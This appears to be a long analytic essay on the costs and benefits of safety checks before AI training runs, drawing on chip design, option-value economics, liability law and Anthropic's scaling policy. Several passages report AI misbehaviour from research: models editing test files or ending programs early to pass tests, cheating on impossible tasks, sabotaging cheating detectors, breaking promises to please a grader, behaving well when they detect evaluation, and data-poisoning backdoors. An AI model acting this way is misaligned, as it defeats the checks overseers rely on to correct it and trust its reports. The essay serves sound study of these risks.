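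Inspecting training data may not reveal how it will affect a model. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence with an obvious meaning and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the same method passed on a tendency to give harmful answers. No filter that checks the sequences one at a time would find anything wrong with them. The effect appeared only when the two models started from the same or nearly the same weights, but developers often train a model on the output of closely related models.

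A filter that catches nearly all dangerous documents can still miss enough to matter. If a collection contains 100,000 of them and the filter catches 99%, the model still learns from 1,000. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase. Dangerous knowledge probably takes more documents to learn than that behavior, but the result shows why the number of missed documents matters as well as the percentage caught.

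### Auditing tasks and rewards

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to grade them. Both exist before the run, so an auditor can check them in advance for ways to earn a reward without doing the work, some of which are easy to find. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks in which the reward depended on passing tests, and the models learned to edit the test files. A simple automatic rule that test files must be read-only would have prevented this.

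Engineers discover other holes only when a model finds them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes two that appeared while the company was training a reasoning model. In one, the model ended the program before all the tests had run, and the grader treated this as a success. In the other, it raised an error that made the testing software skip the tests. The engineers had missed both, even though they were preparing the tasks for a frontier model.

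Auditors can find more of these holes by having an earlier model try to cheat on the tasks. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered programming tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A solution that followed the instructions could not pass, so any pass meant the model had cheated. On one version, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks. The same approach can show which graders a current model can fool, though a stronger model may fool others.

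Sampling also limits what an audit can rule out. Suppose a run uses 100,000 tasks and an auditor examines 300 at random without finding an exploitable one. The auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the tasks are exploitable, but that could still leave nearly 1,000. With 1,000 such tasks, a model that makes ten attempts at each and has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the exploit on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Training then makes the exploit more likely. Chips are easier to check in this respect, because a circuit doesn't change in response to the tests it passes.

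Flawed training tasks can also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real Anthropic programming tasks that they knew were exploitable. After the model learned to cheat, they asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. This result is a good reason to audit tasks before a run, even for someone who doesn't care about the scores.

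### Forecasting abilities and behaviour

A developer can test trial models for an ability and extrapolate to the final model, as it does for loss. This works for some abilities. Meta used trial models trained with at most 10^22 operations to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model would do on a set of school science questions. The final run used nearly 4,000 times as many operations, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

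Tasks with many steps are harder to forecast. In the invented example below, a model must complete 30 steps correctly and has the same chance of success at each one. Each row represents a larger model than the row above.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

A tester who gave the smallest model 100 attempts would have an 88% chance of seeing no successes and might conclude that the danger was remote. Yet the success rate at each step has risen steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many apparently sudden jumps in ability arise this way, and that a finer measure would make them predictable. To apply such a measure to a dangerous task, somebody must know the steps beforehand and find a way to score each one.

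Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested such forecasts across many tasks and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the setup, such as measuring the loss on different text, could alter the trend.

People without access to the recipe predict less accurately. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, and the score was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%.

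A small test can also miss a fault that shows up only once in a million replies. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, then used the most dangerous questions to forecast the worst cases in a sample up to a thousand times as large. The forecast applies to heavier use of the same model, so before a final run a developer could use the method only on trial models.

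A small trial model may not show harmful behaviour that appears in a larger one. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model trained on the same examples, gave almost none. A developer who had tested the data on the smaller model first would have had little reason to worry.

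### Reward-seeking over one training run

Some faults develop gradually during training, so a trial's length matters as well as its size. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader will reward. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

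The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences reversed. If each copy used the style that the grader preferred in its documents, the model was reward-seeking. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

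The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method identified the right party in most tests. It worked less well on the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences grew as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional European law, the balance between the two sides changed little.

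In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
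| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents. Only the documents that said the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A similar gap appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report.

A trial run used as a safety check before the full run can mislead if it stops too soon, even with the right recipe. The early checkpoint showed a much smaller gap than the late one from the same run. A reward-seeking model may also behave well in safety tests because it detects that it is being graded, so a clean result from an earlier model is weaker evidence than it seems.

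The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo may be different, or the method may have missed the effect. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Either way, nobody can yet predict from a training recipe alone how reward-seeking the finished model will be.

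### Why unrewarded traits spread

A theory of how training changes behaviour might eventually make such predictions possible. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology, where George Price used it to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations. For a trait that can be judged from a model's answers, the equation is

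change in *T* = Cov(*w*, *s*)

where *s* is a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, *T* is its average over all answers, and *w* is the factor by which a training step changes each answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers that show the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the reward depends only on correctness. The model agrees with the user's suggestion in 30% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, or 20% overall. One training step raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 60%, so *w* is 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. Agreement rises to 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10%, which is 22%. It rises even though it isn't directly rewarded, because it is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

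Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and was rewarded only for correct answers. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%. The equation closely matched the measured change in how easily a wrong suggestion swayed the model.

It does so with information that nobody has before a run. The researchers calculated *w* by comparing each answer's probability before and after a training step, which they could do only once the step had happened. The covariance also changes during training. A developer could still use a trial run to measure which unwanted traits tend to accompany high rewards, and treat a strong association as a reason to change the tasks.

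Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) proposes a more ambitious framework, which divides the change in a trait among the training pressures that caused it. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Developers often add variety so that a model can't rely on the quirks of a few tasks, but if the prediction is right, this could encourage the model to try to please the grader, which works on almost all tasks. The prediction only describes a tendency, and a gate would require an estimate of how strong that tendency will be in a particular model.

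### Partial checks and false assurance

Partial checks are still useful if they prevent faults that are hard to remove later. A developer can filter text about biological weapons out of the training data for a small fraction of the cost of training. Safeguards added after a model has learned the material are easier to undo than this filtering. Likewise, if a developer makes its test files read-only before the run, the model can't edit them, and the developer doesn't have to work out what else the model learned from doing so.

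In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to AI safety cases that rest mainly on tests of the finished system. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. On this view, a developer should record before training which dangers it foresaw and how it changed the training recipe in response.

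Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what a developer could disclose, including the planned dates and amount of computing, a description of the data, the expected level of ability, and the plan for monitoring the run. Recipients could compare these items and ask a developer to explain, for example, why it plans an enormous run but expects a weak model. Belfield thinks the burden would be small because companies already hold the information. The list includes monitoring because Belfield accepts that some surprises are unavoidable.

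People may treat a pass as proof of safety. Suppose one recipe in ten would produce a dangerous model, and a check stops 30% of the dangerous recipes and 5% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 recipes, 70 dangerous and 855 harmless ones pass. An approved recipe therefore has a 7.6% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the check. A board or regulator told that a recipe passed may relax much more than that reduction justifies. If a developer then cuts back on monitoring or later tests, the check could do net harm.

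Older industries have had this problem with safety cases. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision already made. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who say safety cases give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. They also note that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

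Whether a safety certificate can be justified before training depends on what it claims. An inspector can verify before the run that no grader receives the model's reasoning. An inspector can also verify that a filter caught 99% of the dangerous documents in a test sample, provided nobody reads this as a claim about the finished model. Nobody can establish at that point that the model will be safe. Developers can reasonably be required to certify the narrower claims before a run, and whoever signs the certificate should state in writing which dangers the checks could not have found.

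## Calculating whether a check before commitment is worth its cost

A company pays for a check even when there is no fault to find, and benefits only when the check finds one. Whether the check is worth its cost depends on how often it finds a fault and how much each discovery saves.

### Building the formula

Suppose a company is about to commit to a design that has a probability *p* of containing a serious fault, and the fault would cost *L*. Without a check, the company loses *p* × *L* on average. Real checks miss some faults, so a check that finds the fault with probability *d* saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average.

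*L* should include only the loss that later checks would not have prevented, so it is easy to overstate. A chip company tests its first chips before it sells any, so for most faults *L* is the price of new masks plus the months of delay, not the cost of a recall. Any money the company must spend to repair a fault found early should also be subtracted from *L*.

*C* is the cost of the check itself, such as engineers' pay, software and, for an AI model, the computing for trial runs. *D* is the cost of delaying work that has to wait for the check. If engineers can finish the check while others are still preparing the training data, *D* is zero.

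Checks also sometimes report a serious fault where there is none. The probability that there is none is 1 − *p*. If the check raises a false alarm in a fraction *f* of those cases, and each false alarm costs *F* in investigation and further delay, the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*. The whole formula is then

net value = *p*·*d*·*L* − *C* − *D* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*F*

If a check looks for several kinds of fault, the company adds up *p*·*d*·*L* for each kind but counts *C* and *D* only once.

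Often nobody knows *d*. In that case it helps to turn the formula round and ask how good the check would have to be. With no false alarms, it breaks even when

*d* = (*C* + *D*) ÷ (*p*·*L*)

If this comes out above 1, even a perfect check would lose money.

All the inputs in the examples below are illustrative. They also set *f* to zero, which flatters the check.

### A chip

Suppose a chip has a 50% chance of a serious fault before the check, and the check finds 60% of such faults. A new mask set costs $40 million, roughly the earlier figure for a 3 nm process, and the delay from a respin costs another $60 million. The check costs $25 million, including the delay it causes.

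| | Masks and delay | Masks alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a fault (*L*) | $100 million | $40 million |
| Gain from the check (0.5 × 0.6 × *L*) | $30 million | $12 million |
| Cost of the check (*C* + *D*) | $25 million | $25 million |
| Net value | $5 million | −$13 million |
| Break-even *d* | 50% | 125% |

The check is worth its cost, but someone who counted only the savings on masks would cancel it. Masks matter even less on older processes. If a 28 nm set costs $2.25 million, as Khazraee and colleagues estimated, the same check would save only $675,000 in masks.

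The formula also shows when to stop checking. After the first check, the chance of a remaining fault is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If a second check finds 60% of the remaining faults, it saves an expected 0.2 × 0.6 × $100 million, or $12 million, but costs another $25 million. The company should therefore tape out and accept the 20% chance of a respin.

### A $500 million training run

In the earlier example, a training run costs $5 million a day for 100 days. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a bug has spoiled the recipe, and that a check before the run would find such a bug half the time. The gain from the check is then 0.2 × 0.5 × *L*, or a tenth of *L*.

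If engineers would otherwise notice the bug on day 20, *L* is $100 million and the check gains $10 million. If they would notice only at the end, *L* is $500 million and it gains $50 million. (These figures leave out the cost of finishing the model late, which would make the check more valuable.)

The cost of waiting counts against the check. Leaving the processors idle for a four-week check costs 28 days at $5 million a day, or $140 million. Even a perfect check wouldn't be worth that, since it would gain at most $100 million. A $10 million gain would cover two idle days, and a $50 million gain would cover ten.

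Few companies would leave the processors idle, though, because they normally have a queue of experiments to move forward. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use processors less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, so the company does lose something by switching. If it loses a tenth of the value of the computing time, the delay costs $14 million. Ignoring the cost of the check itself, the results are:

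| | Bug otherwise found on day 20 | Bug otherwise found at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the check | $10 million | $50 million |
| Net value, processors idle | −$130 million | −$90 million |
| Net value, processors on other work | −$4 million | $36 million |

The last row leaves out the cost of releasing the model four weeks later, which may be larger than all the others. A company that expects to lose customers to a rival in those weeks could easily put that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. So the checks that make financial sense for the developer are mostly quick ones, or ones that engineers can do alongside other preparation, and developers already do many of these.

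### Harm to people outside the company

The calculation changes when *L* includes external harm. Suppose the finished model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a disaster costing $1 trillion. (This equals 100,000 deaths at $10 million each, somewhat less than the value American government agencies use.) The expected harm is $1 billion. If a check before the run has a 10% chance of finding the danger, its expected benefit is 0.001 × 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $100 million.

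The developer will probably test the finished model too. If later gates would prevent 90% of the harm, only $100 million of expected harm is left for the earlier check to work on, and it gains $10 million. Both figures are proportional to *d*:

| Chance that the check finds the danger (*d*) | Gain with no later gates | Gain if later gates prevent 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $100,000 |
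| 1% | $10 million | $1 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $50 million |

With no later gates, a check that idles the processors for four weeks, at a cost of $140 million, breaks even at a *d* of 14%. With later gates, even a perfect check wouldn't be worth that cost. If the processors have other work and the delay costs $14 million, the check breaks even at a *d* of 1.4% without later gates and 14% with them.

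The right-hand column assumes that the early check is as good at finding the dangers that later gates would miss as those they would catch. It may be worse or better at finding the ones they would miss. If the early check and the later gates rely on similar tests of behaviour, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the early check will add almost nothing. A filter that removes text about biological weapons from the training data works differently from a test of the finished model, so it may prevent some of the harm that the test would miss. For someone choosing checks to put before a run, how much a check catches that later gates would miss matters more than how many faults it finds on its own.

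The external-harm term doesn't include the cost of the run. If a $5 million run had the same chance of producing the same disaster, the check would gain the same $100 million, twenty times what the run cost. The check would also be cheaper, because a $5 million run lasting 100 days uses $50,000 of computing a day, so four idle weeks would cost $1.4 million instead of $140 million. A rule that covers only expensive runs therefore makes sense only to the extent that those runs are more dangerous. They may well be, since more computing generally produces a more capable model, but the case for the rule would then rest on *p* and *L* rather than on the cost of the run.

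If *L* includes harm to outsiders, *D* should include the benefits they lose by waiting. Suppose a model would be worth $2 billion a year to the public until a better one replaced it on some fixed date. Releasing it four weeks late would cost the public about $150 million, more than the check gains in the main example. Anyone who counts the external harm but leaves out the external benefit will approve too many checks.

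The examples ignore false alarms, which are a particular problem when the danger is rare. Suppose the same check also stops 5% of harmless runs. Of 100,000 runs, 100 are dangerous and the check stops 10 of them. It also stops 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 500 is real. If each false alarm idles the processors for another four weeks, it adds about $7 million to the average cost per run, which the formula can include. The effect on staff is harder to include. After hundreds of false alarms, they might start to let runs proceed despite an alarm, which would reduce *d*.

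The weakest inputs are the probability of disaster and its size. Nobody has measured either, and it is doubtful whether any sum of money makes sense for human extinction. A reader who puts the probability at one in a hundred will get a completely different answer from one who puts it at one in a million. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it shows what each side has to believe. Someone who wants a four-week gate with idle processors and no later gates must believe that *p*·*d*·*L* is more than $140 million, and can be asked for evidence about *d*.

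### The value of waiting

So far, delay has counted only as a cost, but it can also have value if the company learns from it. Two papers made this point about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth if preserved. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, took the case of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest, and proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies.

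*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a two-period example. A company can build a factory for $800, and once built it has no other use. The factory would make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

If the company builds now, it gets $100 this year and an average of $100 in every later year. Those payments are worth $1,100 today, so the profit is $300. By the usual rule, the company should go ahead.

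If the company waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price rises. The factory will then be worth $1,650 and cost $800, for a profit of $850. If the price falls, the factory would be worth $550, so the company doesn't build and loses nothing. The average profit is $425 next year, which is worth $386 today. The option value of waiting is the $86 by which this exceeds the profit from building now.

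The formula for a check gives the same $86. The "fault" is a fall in the price, so *p* is 0.5, and waiting a year is certain to reveal it, so *d* is 1. If the price falls, the company saves $250 next year by not building, which is worth $227 today. Waiting costs the company the first year's $100 of income but saves it $73 because it pays for the factory a year later, so *D* is $27. The result is 0.5 × 1 × $227 − $27, or about $86.

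If the factory costs less than $642, the company should build at once, because the income it would lose by waiting is worth more than the chance to avoid a mistake. Arrow and Fisher had made a similar argument about land, that irreversibility makes a project less attractive but a good enough project should still go ahead.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the environmental and the business versions of option value are formally the same. If *A* and *B* are the uncertain results of two choices, and E means the average, both versions come to

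E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

The first part is the average result of picking the better option after the news arrives. The second is the result of having to pick beforehand, using averages. The difference can't be negative, because a person who hears the news can always ignore it. It is zero when no possible news would change the choice.

This is the value of the information alone, before subtracting the cost of waiting for it. Fisher stresses that postponement has this value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, also says that there is nothing to gain by delay if more time won't reduce the uncertainty.

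If a developer sets a finished recipe aside for four weeks before training and does nothing, it will learn very little about the model the recipe would produce. It may learn more if its staff spend those weeks on trial runs and audits, or if another laboratory publishes something relevant. A rule that requires only a waiting period before the run yields almost no information, so it should specify what the developer must find out during the wait.

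Option value may also be a small part of the total. In a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, described by the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered much less than correctly valuing ordinary things, such as the forest's benefits to other countries. Something similar is likely for AI, where raising the estimated probability of disaster from one in a thousand to one in a hundred multiplies the expected loss by ten.

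### When only proceeding brings the information

In Pindyck's example the price changes whether or not the company builds, but in other cases people can find out only by going ahead. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and the economist Myrick Freeman independently pointed out that this can reverse the conclusion.

If the company could discover the new price only by selling widgets from its own factory, it would learn nothing by waiting a year. It would pay $800 next year for a factory worth $1,100 on average, and that $300 profit is worth $273 today. Building now is worth $300, so the company should build now.

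*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls the two cases independent and dependent learning. Fisher and Hanemann accept the reversal but ask how often it applies. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but biologists can find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants without anyone cutting down trees. Fisher and Hanemann argue that the uncertainty in environmental disputes is usually like the forest case.

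They also ask how much development it takes to learn. If a small amount is enough, the best plan is to do that much and then pause to see the results. Suppose the widget company can build a factory a tenth of the size for $80, and its sales will reveal the price. The small factory is worth a tenth of $300, or $30. The company can then decide on the other nine-tenths knowing the price, which is worth nine-tenths of $386, or $348. The total is $378, almost as much as if learning were free.

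Developers make trial runs for this reason, and chip companies put risky blocks on shared test wafers. The plan fails if the company can't learn what it needs to know from the small version. If only a full factory would show the price, the company is back to choosing between $300 now and $273 later. Likewise, a developer can't learn much from a trial run about a behaviour that appears only in large models.

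*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, finds that a company should pay for a pilot only if it costs no more than the discounted value it is expected to add to the later decision. A pilot that produces an impressive demonstration isn't worth much if the company learns nothing it can use again. The same test applies to a trial before a safety gate. If the developer would start the final run whatever the trial showed, the trial has no value as a check.

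An auditor can inspect the data and the graders before a training run begins, so delaying the run for that inspection can be worthwhile. Trial runs can help the developer forecast some of what the finished model will be able to do and how it will behave when someone tries to misuse it, but the developer has to train the model to be sure.

### Economic models of AI adoption

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they made different assumptions about learning.

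Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to its capability by then, and some can't switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss.

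In their numerical example, the estimated chance of a disaster ever happening starts at 20%. If one happens, it comes after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't go back. Under the model's updating rule, each year without a disaster lowers the estimate, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years when the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 when it adds 1.8.

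In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is larger than its output. Faster improvement makes the damage greater if the technology goes wrong. It also puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a short delay now loses little of it. When the possible damage is small, a faster-growing technology should spread sooner.

The long delays also depend on the two technologies starting out equally good, so there is little to lose by waiting in the early years.

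These results support caution over decades, but give little support for a short pause. At the model's rate of learning, four weeks without a disaster would reduce the 20% to about 19.9%. For a check before a training run to be useful, people have to learn much faster than this, which requires actively looking for the danger.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however many sectors adopt a technology. They defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before the technology is widespread. But they add that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

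In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes that assumption. The model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the harm is discovered in the first period equals the share of people who have adopted it. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which evidence of harm can appear without any adoption.

The following numbers are invented, but they follow Gans's set-up. A technology brings $1 billion of benefits in each of two years, but has a 35% chance of also doing $3 billion of damage each year. Using it loses $50 million a year on average, so without any learning, nobody should adopt it.

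| How people learn of the harm | Can they stop using it? | Best adoption in year one | Expected value over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | None | $0 |
| Only by using it | Yes | Full | $600 million |
| Only by using it | No | About half | $100 million |
| In a laboratory, with certainty | Either | None | $650 million |

In the second row, people accept an average loss of $50 million in the first year to learn whether the technology is harmless. There is a 65% chance that it is, in which case they gain $1 billion in the second year. In the third row, they can't withdraw what they have adopted, so they start with about half. In the last row, they learn everything from the laboratory, so they have no reason to adopt early.

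If people are more optimistic, irreversibility slows adoption. With a 25% chance of harm, using the technology gains an average of $250 million a year, so without learning they would adopt it fully right away. If they can learn by using it but can't undo adoption, the best plan is to start at three-quarters of full use.

According to Gans, laboratories work well when their conditions resemble those in use, as with drugs and building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, a short test of an AI tutor might show that students stop doing their own work, but not how schools would adapt over several years.

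Timing matters for safety research too, because stronger models may help more with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause in development with a later one of the same length. In its scenario, a developer with a 12-month lead spends the whole lead on a pause and moves its research computing to safety, which makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. An early pause protects more of the development that follows, so a later pause is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the earlier findings would have lost some of their value by the time they were needed.

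None of this directly gives a rule for training, because Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans all model adoption. Gans opens with the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and treats it as a call to delay adoption. But a developer can train and test a model and then decide not to release it, which is much closer to Gans's laboratory than to adoption. A check that stops the training run also prevents the tests that would have shown whether the model was dangerous.

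A model could cause harm even before its release, since thieves might copy the weights or the model might do harm while the company is using it internally. In the trillion-dollar example, later gates fail to prevent $100 million of expected harm. Suppose half of that comes from theft and internal accidents. A check before the run that finds 10% of all the dangers would prevent $10 million of harm. The developer could instead spend the same money on protecting the weights and restricting what the model can do during tests. This would prevent more harm than the check if it eliminated more than 20% of the $50 million of harm from theft and accidents.

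## Who holds the gate and who bears the harm

Chip companies don't need to be told to check their designs, because they pay for their own mistakes. AI developers also run checks to protect their own money. No regulator made OpenAI carry out large trial runs before GPT-4.5 or Marin register its forecasts.

The incentive is weaker when a fault would hurt somebody else. Suppose, as before, that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and that a $200 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth taking. But a developer that could pay at most $100 billion in damages saves only $50 million in expected damages, because beyond that point it is bankrupt and the victims bear the loss. If the victims have only an even chance of winning in court, it saves $25 million. Both savings are less than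 the cost of the precaution, so a developer that considered only its own finances would skip it.

Developers also care about their reputations, and many of their staff care about safety for its own sake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic, the company he runs, because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This probably helps, but it works only for practices that recruits can see and care about.

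### When a rule does better than a lawsuit

The law can make a company pay for harm afterwards (liability) or require precautions beforehand (regulation). In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) lists four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

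Liability works well where companies know more than regulators, because it lets companies choose their own precautions. It is also cheap when accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to inspect every company. Rules work better where the harm could exceed what the company owns, or where victims would struggle to prove who caused it.

Both conditions that favour rules apply to frontier models. No developer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. If someone used a model to make a weapon, the victims would have to show that the person would not have succeeded without it, and nobody could sue after human extinction. The cost of running the rules is a minor objection because only a few companies train frontier models.

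Limited knowledge makes it hard to write good rules, especially about training. A developer knows far more about its training recipe than a regulator does, but even the developer can't reliably forecast which recipes will produce a dangerous model. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports requiring specific precautions known to help, such as protecting the weights from theft, more than it supports having officials judge whether a recipe is safe.

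Shavell also argued that regulation and liability can work better together. A regulator sets one standard for companies that differ, so the standard will be too lax for the riskiest of them, and liability gives those companies a reason to do more. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), similarly says that regulation should add to liability and that obeying the regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this, though not on much else.

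In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes changing liability law instead. If a model caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could award punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would then pay while it still had the money. But this works only if small accidents come before large ones and resemble them.

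### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known gate on training was one that Anthropic imposed on itself through its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy was the first framework of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

The policy listed dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and matched them with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. The company later described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate measures.

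Under the first version, Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months, and whenever their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. A model might become dangerous between two tests, so the tests had to give warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. The gate therefore depended on a forecast of the model's abilities. In its published version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict the margin with confidence. The second version, of October 2024, dropped the sixfold figure.

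The second version also widened an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would press the American government to act.

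Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing the weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added two publications, a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, expected some people to be upset (*responsible scaling policy v3*, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

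### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that pauses loses its ability to do useful safety research. Economists call this a collective action problem.

In this invented example, two developers are each deciding whether to delay a run by four weeks. A delay costs a developer $14 million because its computers do less productive work, as in the earlier example. A developer that delays alone also loses customers worth $300 million to its rival. Each delay lowers the chance of a disaster that would ruin both companies, which is worth $25 million to each of them. The table shows what a developer gains or loses.

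| | Rival delays | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | +$36 million | −$289 million |
| Developer goes ahead | +$325 million | $0 |

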